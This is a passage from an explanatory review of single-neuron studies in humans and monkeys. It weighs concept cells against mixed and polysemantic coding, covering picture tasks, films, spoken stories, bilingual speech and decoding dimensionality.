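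The strict threshold also misses weak effects, probably more often for interactions than for main effects, because the team had 150 presentations of each picture but only 30 of each combination. To check, they measured effect sizes in all the neurons, including those that passed no test. The effect size was the share of the variation in a neuron's firing that a factor explained, after setting aside what the other factors explained. Averaged over patients, it was 0.114 for pictures, 0.059 for questions and 0.036 for the interaction. Shuffling the labels gave 0.034 for all three. The interaction was therefore real but tiny, so the threshold is unlikely to have hidden many strong combination cells for these pictures and questions.

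The team also tested whether linear decoders still worked when the context changed, which is known as cross-condition generalisation. With 151 neurons pooled from different sessions, a decoder identified the picture 99.5% of the time (chance was 25%), and it was just as accurate when fitted under one question and tested under the others. A decoder for the question was 86.6% accurate (chance was 20%) and still reached 76.4% when fitted on one picture and tested on the rest.

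No one could decode the question this accurately from one patient. The pooled decoder treated neurons from different people as if they belonged to one brain, and the team had selected those neurons because they showed the relevant effect. Decoding from all the neurons in a single session was 23% to 30% accurate, depending on the question.

### The same person in two stories

In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) placed the same person in different stories. Nine patients learned four short stories in each session, usually two about each of two people. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu Falls at Christmas and runs into Jackie Chan, who compliments the narrator's colourful shirt. The patients saw a picture with each sentence and later retold each story after seeing only its first picture.

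Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 distinguished the two people (or, in a few sessions, two places) while the patients were learning the stories. Only one of the 33 also distinguished the two stories about the same person. The researchers could test 22 of the 33 during the retelling, and none of those distinguished the stories. While learning, the patients had seen the same photograph of Jackie Chan in both of his stories, so the units could have been responding to the photograph. During the retelling, the patients had no photograph of him to look at.

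Rey and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether any difference falls within a set margin. At least 95% of the comparisons passed. A decoder that used every unit in a session identified the person 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for each.

This conflicts less than it seems to with the 200 neurons in the Bonn study that had a question effect. The Bonn patients saw 120 pictures after each question, and even then the decoders did only slightly better than chance within a session. Rey and colleagues presented each story only 10 to 15 times and recorded about half as many units per session, so they could easily have missed a signal that weak. The contexts also differed, since a question changes what the patient has to do with a picture, whereas a story about Iguazu need not change how the patient looks at Jackie Chan.

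If the cells for a person respond the same way in both stories, something else must distinguish the stories. Rey and colleagues suggest that a memory of meeting someone consists of the cells for that person and the cells for the place being active together. Each cell could then keep its meaning, and only the combination would be specific to the event. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, found cells that could work this way. Patients had to remember where each picture had appeared on a three-by-three grid. Some neurons responded to particular pictures, while 8.8% of parahippocampal neurons responded to particular squares. Both kinds still responded to their preferred pictures or squares when the patients recalled the locations.

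Picture cells in the amygdala, hippocampus and entorhinal cortex fired more strongly for pictures whose location the patient later remembered. So even if a cell's preferred picture stays the same, labeling the cell by that picture leaves out the information its firing rate carries about memory.

### Firing for something that is not on the screen

An earlier experiment with the Bonn task clearly showed that a concept cell can fire when its concept is not being shown. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) identified 61 cells that responded to exactly one of the four pictures and also to questions containing its name. One of these cells responded to a tie. When a patient had to compare the tie with a strawberry shown after it, the cell fired again during the strawberry, about 400 milliseconds later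 than it normally did for the tie. Thirty-three of the 61 cells showed such late responses to pictures they otherwise did not respond to.

Two control tasks help explain why. In one, the patients saw the same sequence of pictures but only had to count red crosses, and the late responses disappeared. In the other, the question named a third object, and the patients compared each picture with that object instead of the other picture. The tie cell no longer fired for a strawberry that followed a tie. But if the question named the tie, the cell fired for both pictures that followed. So the cell fired for the strawberry only when the patient had to think about a tie while looking at the strawberry.

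These cells are therefore poor indicators of what is on the screen. An observer who counted spikes without considering their timing would sometimes report a tie when the patient was looking at a strawberry. The cells are better indicators of what the patient has in mind, and the label "tie" is correct if it means that the patient has a tie in mind.

Whether such a cell counts as pure or mixed depends on the same choice of variables. If the variables are the first picture, the second picture and the task, the cell has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because it fires for a strawberry only after a tie and only when the patient has to compare them. If the variable is whether the patient is thinking about a tie, the cell has pure selectivity. The second description is simpler, but researchers have to infer the patient's thoughts from the task, and in a less controlled setting they might easily mistake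 these late responses for noise or an unrelated preference.

Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues (2024), in *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, recorded from the hippocampus while patients read. Cells selective for a particular noun became active again when the patients reached a pronoun that referred to it. "She" can refer to any woman, so neither its letters nor its dictionary meaning can explain why a cell for one woman responds to it. The patient has to work out who "she" is. This strongly supports the idea that the cell's activity follows the person and not a set of pictures and words, but it does not show that readers need these cells to understand the pronoun.

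### Learning a new association

In the experiments described so far, the cells kept their preferences, and the changes in their firing came from what the patients were doing or thinking about. Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) found in *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* that the preferences can also change within half an hour. They looked for cells that responded to a person but not to a landmark, or the reverse. They then showed the patient a composite picture of the person at that landmark, tested whether the patient had learned the pair, and measured the cell's responses to separate pictures of the person and the landmark.

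One hippocampal cell initially fired at 13.1 spikes per second for a member of the patient's family and at 3.6 for the Eiffel Tower, no different from its baseline. After the patient learned to associate the two, the cell fired at 7.6 spikes per second for the tower and 9.4 for the relative. Of 51 units that responded to a picture before learning, 21 (41%) began to respond to its new partner. Their responses to unrelated pictures did not change significantly. Patients typically learned a pair within two trials, and the firing rose abruptly at about the same time.

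The cells became harder to read as a result. Before learning, a decoder using one of these 21 units could tell the original picture from its partner 72% of the time on average. After learning, this fell to 56%, where chance is 50%. The cell still responded to the relative, so the label from the morning's screening was still correct, but an observer relying on it would now sometimes mistake a response to the Eiffel Tower for a response to the relative.

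The cell's preference may not have changed, and the tower may simply have reminded the patient of the relative, as the strawberry made patients think of the tie. If so, the response to the tower should come later than the response to the relative, as it did in 8 of the 21 units. Ison and colleagues found no significant difference in timing in the other 13 and concluded that these units had begun to respond to the new picture directly. That is plausible, but with so few trials the test could have missed a modest delay.

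An association might also form between two cells without changing what either of them responds to. In a 2026 experiment, Bausch and colleagues examined 40 pairs of neurons, each made up of an entorhinal neuron that responded to a picture and a hippocampal neuron that responded to a question. After the experiment, but not before it, the entorhinal neuron tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before the hippocampal one. The pairs came from only six sessions with four patients, and only three of those sessions showed the effect clearly on their own. If the effect is real, recording neurons one at a time would miss part of what a patient learns.

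Ison and colleagues could not follow their cells for days or weeks to find out whether the new responses lasted. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, instead studied associations that patients already had. They used recordings from 49 patients who had looked at about 100 pictures, with no learning task, and selected 261 units that responded to more than one picture. They measured how closely two people or places were related by counting how often their names appeared together on web pages. As Rey and colleagues also found in 2018, pictures that drove the same unit were mostly related, and visual similarity did not explain this. In a smaller set of sessions, the patients' own ratings gave the same result. One cell responded to three of the patient's relatives and to two celebrities whom the patient associated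 with one of them.

Reminding is a less likely explanation here. The responses began after 253 milliseconds on average, compared with 409 milliseconds in an earlier experiment where patients recalled a picture from a cue. The patients also had no reason to recall particular associations while viewing a hundred pictures. These cells therefore seem to have been tuned to more than one concept before the session began.

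Such sharing is rare, however. De Falco and colleagues put the chance that a cell also responds to a closely related picture at about 4%, similar to the overlap between Bill and Hillary Clinton. They contrast this with the roughly 40% of cells that gained a new association in the learning experiment, and infer that most of those early changes fade. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because Ison and colleagues accepted much weaker responses and tested pictures that the patient had just seen together many times.

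The 4% also means that an observer who knows only one person a cell responds to, and guesses that it also responds to the most closely related person, will be wrong about 96% of the time.

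## Recordings during films and spoken stories

Films and spoken stories present many more people and things than a picture screening, and researchers don't choose them to match what the recorded neurons respond to. Recordings made during them can therefore show whether neurons in the medial temporal lobe still look selective when a patient follows something closer to ordinary life. But it is much harder to tell what triggered any one burst of spikes.

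### A romantic comedy

For *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity* (2025), Gerken, Darcher and colleagues recorded 2,286 units while 29 patients watched *500 Days of Summer*, an 83-minute film dubbed into German. For every frame, the team marked which of three main characters were visible, whether the scene was indoors or outdoors, and whether the camera angle or the scene had just changed.

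They first looked for single neurons whose firing changed when a character appeared. An appearance counted if the character had been off screen for at least a second and then stayed on screen for at least a second. Only 46 neurons, or 2%, responded to Summer, the female lead. Changes of camera angle had a far larger effect, with 193 of the 373 parahippocampal neurons responding to them.

A sparse code predicts that few cells will respond, so finding only two percent is not evidence against concept cells. If each neuron responds to 0.54% of the things a person knows, as Waydo and colleagues estimated, about 12 of the 2,286 neurons should respond to Summer. Gerken and colleagues also chose the film because its actors were little known in Germany, which may have reduced the number of responses, since earlier work had found more selective responses to people the patient knows.

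The team then tried to decode the characters from the whole population. They pooled the neurons of all 29 patients, lined up by film frame, and measured the results with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Tom, the male lead, is visible in about 80% of the frames, so a decoder that always predicts "Tom" is right 80% of the time. Its chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is 0, while a perfect decoder has a kappa of 1. The kappas for the three characters were between 0.23 and 0.32. Summer's was 0.31, and since she is visible in about half the frames, this corresponds to roughly 66% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance.

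The main decoder was a recurrent neural network, which can use the order and timing of spikes. It received 1.6 seconds of activity around each frame as a sequence of 20 steps. A linear decoder that ignored the sequence did just as well for the characters, and scrambling the order of the steps made little difference. The information about who is on screen therefore seems to lie in how much the neurons fire, and a weighted sum is enough to extract it. The recurrent network did better than the linear decoder for scene and camera cuts.

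No single patient's neurons did as well as the pooled population. For Summer, kappa was above 0.2 in four patients and close to zero in some others. The amygdala gave the best results of any region for Summer, while the hippocampus, where the Jennifer Aniston cell was found, reached only 0.09.

Every study of this kind needs to check how it separates training frames from test frames, because neighbouring frames of a film look almost the same and the activity of neurons changes slowly. When the team assigned frames to the two sets at random, the kappa for Summer was 0.99. When they left at least 32 seconds between training and test frames, it fell to 0.31. The first decoder had mostly learned to recognise moments in the film, which was enough to tell whether Summer was there.

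### Decoding without the responsive cells

Gerken and colleagues tested which neurons the decoder depended on by removing those that responded to Summer and retraining it. It performed about as well as before. When they did the same for camera cuts, performance dropped clearly. They concluded that the brain represents characters with a population code and visual transitions with particular neurons.

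Across the whole medial temporal lobe, the responsive neurons still allowed better decoding of Summer than an equal number of randomly chosen other neurons, although this advantage was not clear within individual regions. But the other neurons' weak signals add up because they outnumber the responsive ones almost fifty to one. Reber and colleagues similarly found that activity in units that passed no response threshold still distinguished categories of pictures.

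A decoder restricted to its 500 most useful neurons reached a kappa of 0.38, which was better than with all 2,286, presumably because the rest added mostly noise. The team made five such rankings from different splits of the data, and 78 neurons were among the top 500 in all five. If the rankings were random, we would expect about one. The splits share much of their training data, which must explain some of the agreement, but it is hard to explain all of it that way. These 78 neurons came from many patients and all the regions, and their firing showed no clear increase when Summer appeared, so an analysis of one neuron at a time would have missed them.

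It is less clear what the decoder picks up. Scenes with Summer may differ from scenes without her in their setting, music, mood and company, and a decoder can use any of these differences that recur throughout the film. The 32-second gap does not prevent this. Gerken and colleagues also tried a looser label that included frames where Summer was part of the scene but out of shot, which gave a kappa of 0.27. Neurons that follow whom the patient has in mind, as the "tie" cell did, could produce this result, but so could neurons that follow the scene. A better test would be to fit the decoder on one film and apply it to another with the same actress.

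### Distances between words

Speech lets researchers study thousands of concepts in under an hour, but they need a measure of how the concepts relate to each other. They usually use an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a word. The model learns these lists from large amounts of text, and words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. In a static embedding, such as Word2Vec, "bank" always has the same list. Models such as BERT or GPT-2 produce contextual embeddings, which depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different lists when it means a river bank and a savings bank.

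Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while patients listened to stories. They represented each word as a list of every neuron's activity while the word was heard, and found that words further apart in a contextual embedding also had more different lists. Individual neurons responded to words from several unrelated categories, so the meaning seemed to lie in the pattern across neurons.

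With Word2Vec, a static embedding, Franch and colleagues found the reverse relation, in which words placed close together produced more different activity than words placed far apart. They also found a reversed relation among words with very similar meanings, even with contextual embeddings. They suggest that the hippocampus represents similar words with more distinct activity so that noise is less likely to confuse them. That is plausible for a region that has to keep similar memories separate. The reversals also mean that whether a neuron's preferred words count as "related" depends partly on which embedding the researchers use.

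### Predicting a neuron's response to 50,000 nouns

The most direct challenge to concept cells comes from Yan and Hayden (2026), in *Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, which describes a preprint from the same group. "Polysemantic" is a term from research on artificial networks, for a unit that responds to several unrelated things. The group recorded 498 hippocampal neurons in 15 patients who listened to six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, a total of 7,346 words in 47 minutes. Their analysis works like this:

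1. Take each noun in the stories and look up its contextual embedding in GPT-2. Reduce this to 100 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₁₀₀, that capture most of the variation between words.
2. For each neuron, fit a weighted sum that predicts its firing from these numbers: rate = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀. The fitting method, ridge regression, penalises large weights so that the formula is less likely to fit noise.
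3. Test the formula on words that were not used for fitting, to check that it predicts the firing better than the neuron's average rate does.
4. Apply the formula to a standard list of 50,000 nouns and see which ones should make the neuron fire most.

The example neurons had several peaks far apart in the space of meanings. Across the population, these peaks were more evenly spaced than expected by chance.

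Yan and Hayden also divided the activity into 13 modules. Each module is a weighting of all the neurons and has its own list of top-scoring words. If neurons specialised in topics, the words in each list should share a topic, even one as loose as "things related to Christmas". In only one list were the words more closely related than randomly chosen words. Eight lists were no different from chance, and the words in the other four were less closely related than random words, which Yan and Hayden call overdispersion.

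Tests of single neurons are more relevant than tests of modules, because a module that combined a cell for dogs with a cell for banks would look mixed even if each cell responded to only one concept. Yan and Hayden report that in single neurons, too, the nouns that drew the strongest responses tended to be further apart in meaning than random nouns, whether they took the top 10 or the top 100.

For comparison, the researchers simulated concept cells that responded to between 0.2% and 1% of items, the range that Waydo and colleagues gave. Unlike the real neurons, the simulated cells had single narrow peaks, much sparser responses, and activity patterns whose distances from each other had almost no relation to distances in GPT-2. The real neurons also carried more information per word than the simulated cells, so their broad firing was not just noise.

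### Testing the claim

The maps with several peaks are mostly extrapolation. The patients heard 7,346 words, including repeats and words that are not nouns, so they cannot have heard more than 15% of the 50,000 nouns and probably heard only a percent or two. The predictions for the rest come only from the formula, which gives a high value to any noun with a high weighted sum. Two nouns can both have high sums while having little else in common, so even arbitrary weights might produce several peaks. Ruling this out would require comparing the neurons with random weights as well as with random nouns.

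Yan and Hayden recognised that their method might favour distributed codes, so they repeated the analysis with one that sets most of the weights to zero, and the results held. But this second method reduces the number of word properties a neuron depends on, which does not necessarily reduce the number of words it responds to. A neuron that depended on a single property would still respond to every noun with that property.

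The speed of the stories is another problem. They contain 7,346 words in 47 minutes, so a new word arrives every 0.38 seconds on average. Concept cells often respond to a picture for half a second or more, beginning about 0.3 seconds after it appears. If a cell for dogs responds this way when the patient hears "the dog ate my wallet", some of its spikes will occur during "wallet", and the analysis could count them as a response to wallets. These errors would average out if "dog" came up many times in a story, but most words come up only a few times. In a screening, each picture appears at least six times with nothing else competing for attention.

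Two concepts that are far apart in GPT-2 can also be close together for a particular patient. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a hippocampal neuron that responded to pictures of an aeroplane and to the actor Leslie Nielsen. Nielsen starred in the film *Airplane!*, but without knowing that, one could mistake the neuron for a polysemantic one. GPT-2 may well have learned that connection from text, but it could not have learned a patient's private associations, such as a link between dogs and wallets because an aunt once had a dog called Wallet. Such associations cannot easily explain why favourite nouns are further apart than *random* ones, though, since we would expect the favourite nouns to be at most as scattered as random ones.

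The simulated concept cells were also simpler than real ones. In recordings with pictures, Reber and colleagues found that distances between activity patterns followed categories, and De Falco and colleagues found that the pictures a cell responds to are mostly related to each other. A population that contains real concept cells can therefore have the kind of geometry that the simulated population lacked. The comparison rules out a hippocampus made up entirely of cells that respond strongly to a few items and otherwise carry no information.

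Hardly anybody holds that view. Waydo and colleagues estimate that even a concept cell responds to about a hundred things, so it is polysemantic unless those things are all related. The dispute is therefore about how many things drive a neuron and how closely they are related. Yan and Hayden put the neurons' average selectivity at 0.37, on a scale where 0 means firing equally to all words and 1 means firing to a single word. The standard deviation was 0.31, so some neurons must have been much more selective than others. This scale uses all of a neuron's firing, so it can differ greatly from a count of strong responses, as Magyar and Collins pointed out for pictures.

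Nobody screened these neurons for the concepts they respond to most strongly, either. If a cell responds strongly to 0.5% of concepts and the stories contain 600 different nouns, the stories would include only about three of those concepts, and the recording would consist mostly of the cell's weaker activity.

Yan and Hayden propose a continuum that leaves room for concept cells. Separate pictures without context favour dedicated neurons, while natural speech, in which thousands of concepts pass quickly, favours mixed ones. They compare this with superposition, in which an artificial network stores more features than it has units. But as with the conflicting figures from picture studies, the two kinds of study may measure different parts of the same neurons' activity, with picture studies detecting the strong bursts and speech studies the weak changes.

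Evidence from language already suggests that words do not always produce a dense code. Dijksterhuis and colleagues found noun-selective cells in patients who were reading. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* reports neurons that fired differently only for particular repeated words, in a sparse code that its authors attribute to memories of individual events. The obvious experiment would be to use pictures to find concept cells, then keep recording from them while the patient listens to stories that mention the people pictured.

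### Context in speech

In Yan and Hayden's data, context changed what a neuron responded to far more than it did in the picture experiments. They compared three models of each neuron's firing. The first used only the word, the second added a separate effect of the preceding words, and the third let word and context interact. The third model predicted firing best for almost every length of context. About a quarter of the neurons showed an effect only in this model. These are nonlinear mixed neurons, which a simpler analysis would have missed.

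By contrast, Bausch and colleagues found significant interactions in 50 of 3,109 neurons, and Rey and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of initially unresponsive neurons responded to a person only in a particular story. Part of the difference may be real, because the words before "bank" can change its meaning, whereas Jackie Chan is the same person at the Iguazu Falls as anywhere else. *Attention is all you need (in the brain)* proposes a possible mechanism for this effect of context, in which the population's response to a word is a weighted sum of its usual response and its responses to the surrounding words. If the weights were fixed, this would produce only linear mixing. An interaction would require the weights to depend on the words, as they do in the language models that inspired the idea.

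Other parts of the context result are less secure. Yan and Hayden fitted each neuron's weights on random halves of a story, and found that the weights agreed better between halves of the same story than between halves of different stories. They took this to mean that neurons change their tuning between stories. But random halves of one story share its vocabulary, and their words alternate within seconds of each other, much like the film frames that gave Gerken and colleagues a kappa of 0.99. The weights would therefore agree better within a story even if the tuning never changed. The difference did not grow with the time between stories, which is evidence against gradual drift over the session but does not remove this problem.

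For nouns that occurred at least five times, the more the population's activity differed during the words before two occurrences of a noun, the more it differed during the noun itself. Yan and Hayden interpret this as the hippocampus representing the same word distinctly in different contexts. Activity carrying over from one moment to the next could also produce this correlation.

Although single neurons seemed to change, the distances between words were partly preserved. For nouns that appeared in two stories, the distances in one story correlated with those in the other at 0.21 on average, compared with about zero for mismatched words. This is clearly above chance, but the distances in one story account for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

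### English and Spanish

Bilingual people allow a cleaner test of the same question, because the word changes between languages but its meaning hardly does. *The tower that never fell* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in *Cell* of four patients who grew up with both English and Spanish. They listened to about two hours of matched stories and podcasts in each language, read phrases aloud, and held conversations while researchers recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons.

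Only a few in every hundred neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, such as "friends" and "amigos". Most neurons had different preferences in the two languages, yet the distances between the activity patterns for different words were similar. If "dog" and "cat" produced similar activity, so did "perro" and "gato". Yan explains this as a rotation, in which the same neurons take part in both languages but different directions in their combined activity carry the meaning. A made-up example with two neurons shows how this can work.

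| Word | English: neuron 1 | English: neuron 2 | Spanish: neuron 1 | Spanish: neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog / perro | 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| cat / gato | 8 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| galaxy / galaxia | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

If we plot each word as a point, with one neuron on each axis, the three Spanish words form the same triangle as the English ones, turned by 90 degrees. Dog and cat are 1 apart in both languages, and dog and galaxy are 6.3 apart. But neuron 1 looks like an animal neuron in English and fires most for galaxy in Spanish. A decoder fitted on English might classify a word as an animal when neuron 1 fires above 5, and it would then get all three words wrong in Spanish.

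A code like this would be hard to read by labelling single neurons, and each language would need its own decoder. But its geometry could help researchers find meanings without labels. Someone who knew the English map could in principle rotate the Spanish one until the two matched, and work out which point was "perro" without a dictionary. This would be much harder with real recordings, because the two maps are only similar and thousands of words are harder to line up than three.

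The group also compared these maps with the internal geometry of mBERT, a multilingual language model, and found them broadly alike, although mBERT relied more on spelling. Yan notes that the study had only four patients and two related languages. It also deals mainly with ordinary words. Most neurons did not respond the same way to "dog" and its translation, but this is little evidence about whether concept cells would respond to the same concept in both languages, since a name like Jennifer Aniston does not change between them.

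None of these studies shows that the patient uses the information. Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus* that hippocampal neurons carried information about word meaning even in unconscious patients, who were presumably not following the story in the ordinary sense.

### Word meanings in the prefrontal cortex

*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) reports fairly selective neurons in the prefrontal cortex, so there is no neat division between dedicated neurons in the medial temporal lobe and mixed ones in the prefrontal cortex. The ten main participants listened to about 130 sentences each while awake during surgery to implant deep brain stimulators. The researchers did not screen the neurons beforehand. They used a static embedding to group the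 words into nine domains, such as food, animals, actions and names, and tested whether each neuron fired differently for one domain than for the others.

Of 133 neurons, 19 (14%) were selective, 16 of them for only one domain. A second set of recordings from three people gave a similar share, 29 of 154 neurons. A decoder using the activity of the selective neurons identified a word's domain 31% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. In three participants, a decoder fitted on the sentences was also correct 28% of the time on short stories.

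These neurons are far less selective than concept cells. A domain like food covers many concepts, and "one domain only" means that the neuron passed a statistical test for one domain but not for the other eight. The average selectivity was 0.32 on the researchers' scale, where 1 means that a neuron responds to a single domain and 0 means that it responds to all of them equally. Harvard Magazine's *How Does the Brain Interpret Language in Real-Time?* quotes Ziv Williams, one of the researchers, describing some of the cells as "generalists" that responded to anything related to animals, while others responded only to very specific meanings.

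Their selectivity also depended on context. When participants heard the same words in random order, the average selectivity of nine selective neurons fell from 0.34 to 0.19. Words predictable from the sentence were easier to decode than surprising ones (26% versus 10%). Neurons also distinguished "sun" from "son" more than they distinguished "son" from "dad", so they were not simply responding to sounds.

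The activity of the prefrontal neurons also differed more between words that were further apart in static embeddings, although the correlation was only 0.17. In the hippocampus, Franch and colleagues found the reverse. This may be a real difference between the regions, but the two groups also used different stories and methods. Jamali and colleagues tested whether a neuron responds selectively to one of nine broad domains, whereas Yan and Hayden measured the distance between the nouns it responds to most strongly. Running both analyses on both sets of recordings would show how much of the contrast comes from the choice of analysis.

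When people speak, single neurons represent grammar as well as meaning. Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, recorded neurons across the frontal and temporal cortex during natural conversation. Some neurons tracked a word's part of speech or its grammatical relation to other words, and others tracked sentence structure, such as the transition from one phrase to the next. According to NIH's *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech* (2026), the study had eight patients, and activity from just before they spoke predicted properties of what they were about to say. That activity could not have been a response to the sound of the words, because the patients had not yet said them.

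Cai and colleagues describe a division of labour among these neurons, but also found that the neurons' responses depended on the particular sentence and encoded information in combination. A neuron that responds to nouns at the start of a phrase is easy enough to describe in words, even though it mixes two variables. The prefrontal cortex therefore contains neurons that an observer could roughly label, as well as the mixed ones it is better known for.

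## Mixed selectivity in monkey prefrontal cortex

Mixed neurons are known mostly from experiments on monkeys. *Why neurons mix* (Fusi, Miller and Rigotti, 2016) reports that when researchers train a monkey on a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons take part in it. If each neuron could take part in only one task, two or three tasks would use all the neurons in the region. Many neurons must therefore take part in several tasks, and knowing what a neuron responds to in one task may not help much in predicting what it responds to in another.

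### Two objects and two kinds of test

Much of the argument rests on one set of recordings that Melissa Warden and Earl Miller made from 237 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. In the recognition test, it then saw a second sequence and had to indicate whether the two sequences matched. In the recall test, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two it had seen earlier, in their original order. The tests came in blocks, so the monkey knew which one to expect. With four objects to draw from, there were 4 × 3 = 12 possible sequences, and the two tests brought the total to 24 conditions.

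Fusi and colleagues review an analysis of these recordings that they and four others published in 2013. Experimenters looking for neurons that represent the type of test normally pick those whose average firing differs between recall and recognition. The 2013 team removed this difference by altering the spike counts so that each neuron's average was the same for both tests, and a decoder could still tell the tests apart. Decoding also still worked when they did the same for the first object and for the second.

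For example, a neuron might fire at 15 spikes per second for object A in recall and object B in recognition, and at 5 for the other two combinations. Its average is 10 in both tests, but anyone who knows from other neurons which object was shown can identify the test from this neuron's firing rate. If the neurons had added separate effects of object and test, equalising the averages would have removed all their information about the test, so any that remained must have come from nonlinear mixing.

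The procedure only rules out perfect linear decoding, though. If every neuron has the same average in both tests, so does any weighted sum of the neurons, and no threshold on that sum can put all 12 recall conditions on one side and all 12 recognition conditions on the other. A threshold could still classify 23 of the 24 conditions correctly if the remaining one were extreme enough to balance the averages. The result is good evidence that nonlinear mixing exists, but it doesn't measure how strong the mixing is.

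### Why one conjunctive neuron helps

The theoretical case for mixing depends on what a downstream neuron can compute from its inputs. In the simplest model, the neuron is a linear decoder that fires if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose its inputs are one pure colour neuron and one pure shape neuron, and a monkey sees the red and green circles and squares from the earlier example. If we plot the two firing rates against each other, the four pictures lie at the corners of a square. The downstream neuron can respond to any group of pictures that a straight line separates from the rest.

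Each picture either makes it fire or doesn't, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible ways to split the pictures.

| The downstream neuron fires for | Possible splits | Splits a straight line can make |
|---|---|---|
| All four pictures or none | 2 | 2 |
| One picture | 4 | 4 |
| Three pictures | 4 | 4 |
| Two pictures with the same colour or the same shape | 4 | 4 |
| Two pictures at opposite corners | 2 | 0 |
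| Total | 16 | 14 |

One of the two groupings that fail puts the red circle with the green square, which the earlier proof ruled out. The other is its complement, the red square and the green circle, each of which has exactly one of the features "red" and "circle".

Now add a third neuron that fires only for the red circle. This lifts one corner of the square off the page, and the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. A flat plane can separate any group of its corners from the rest, so all 16 splits are possible. The equation for the downstream neuron's total shows why:

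total = *a* + *b* × (red) + *c* × (circle) + *d* × (red and circle)

With four adjustable numbers, the decoder can give each of the four pictures any total. For "exactly one of red and circle", *a* is 0, *b* and *c* are 1, and *d* is −2, so the red square and the green circle get 1 and the other two get 0. Without the third neuron there is no *d*, and a linear mixed neuron would not supply it, because its firing is a sum of the other two effects. Tye and colleagues show that such a neuron tilts the square formed by the four responses in space but leaves it flat.

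Fusi and colleagues count the constant *a* as one dimension, so the square has three dimensions and the tetrahedron has four, the most that four conditions allow. In general, *n* variables with *k* values each produce *kⁿ* conditions, and a population with only pure or linear mixed neurons can reach at most *n*(*k* − 1) + 1 dimensions. In the monkeys' task, the first and second objects contribute three dimensions each, and the type of test and the constant contribute one each. Such a population can therefore reach at most 8 dimensions, whereas nonlinear mixing could reach 24.

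Two splits out of 16 is a small loss, but the loss grows quickly as conditions are added. The 24 conditions allow 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, splits. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem implies that a linear decoder with only 8 dimensions can make at most 781,312 of them, less than 5%. With more dimensions, an animal can learn a new rule by changing the weights onto a downstream neuron, without changing the neurons that feed it.

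### Counting dimensions in noisy neurons

Dimensionality is harder to measure in real neurons because noise makes it look higher than it is. Suppose the true average responses to four conditions lie on a plane. Averages from a limited number of trials will be slightly off, so the four measured points will almost certainly form a tetrahedron. This error might even let a decoder make one of the two impossible splits.

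The 2013 team therefore fitted decoders on some trials and tested them on others. A split that depends on accidental noise will fail on new trials because the noise is different. The number of splits that still work rises steeply with the number of dimensions, so it can be used to measure dimensionality.

Another method uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the responses vary most, then counts those that vary more than the noise does. Fusi and colleagues point out that this method can miss useful dimensions because it compares the signal with the largest noise in any direction. For example, if the firing of three neurons rises and falls together from trial to trial, their sum is very noisy, but this shared noise doesn't affect a decoder that relies on the differences between them.

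The 2013 team estimated what a larger population could do by enlarging theirs through resampling. They relabelled the objects in the responses of recorded neurons, so that a neuron that fired for A followed by B provided an additional neuron that fired for C followed by D. According to Fusi and colleagues, the dimensionality of the enlarged population reached the maximum that the task allows.

Relabelling can't turn a pure neuron into a mixed one, so this high figure still depends on real nonlinear mixing. But relabelling does make the population more diverse, because it can turn a single real neuron that fires only for A followed by B into 12 neurons, one for each sequence. This is reasonable if the brain treats the four objects alike. The estimate therefore describes a plausible larger population, and the 237 recorded neurons alone might not have reached the maximum.

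Counting splits also gives an imprecise estimate of dimensionality near the maximum. By Cover's theorem, a population with 16 of the 24 dimensions could make as many as 95% of the splits. A result close to 100% therefore rules out a population of purely selective neurons but can't easily distinguish 18 dimensions from 24.

The maximum can be unclear. Fusi and colleagues describe a reaching experiment with 27 target directions, where the maximum appears to be 27. But if the neurons responded in nearly the same way to each group of three neighbouring directions, there would effectively be only about nine different conditions.

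High dimensionality doesn't guarantee that a network can compute much, either. *Passing the Message* describes a simulated chain of neural modules in which dimensionality tracked the ability to perform nonlinear computations only in the first few modules.

### What happens when the monkey makes a mistake

The dimensionality of the neurons' responses fell on trials that the monkeys got wrong. Fusi and colleagues report that a decoder could still identify both objects with high accuracy on those trials, which suggests that the monkeys had not missed or forgotten either one. The drop came from the nonlinear part of the responses, so the neurons still carried the information needed for the right answer but no longer combined it in the usual way. Studies of rodents have found a similar drop before errors.

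This is some of the best evidence that mixing matters for behaviour, but it is a correlation. A lapse of attention could weaken the mixing and separately cause the error. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal*, found no appreciable difference in mixing between correct and incorrect trials in a working memory task. They measured mixing in single neurons, so they could have missed a change that appears only across the population. Still, the link between mixing and errors seems to depend on the task or the measure.

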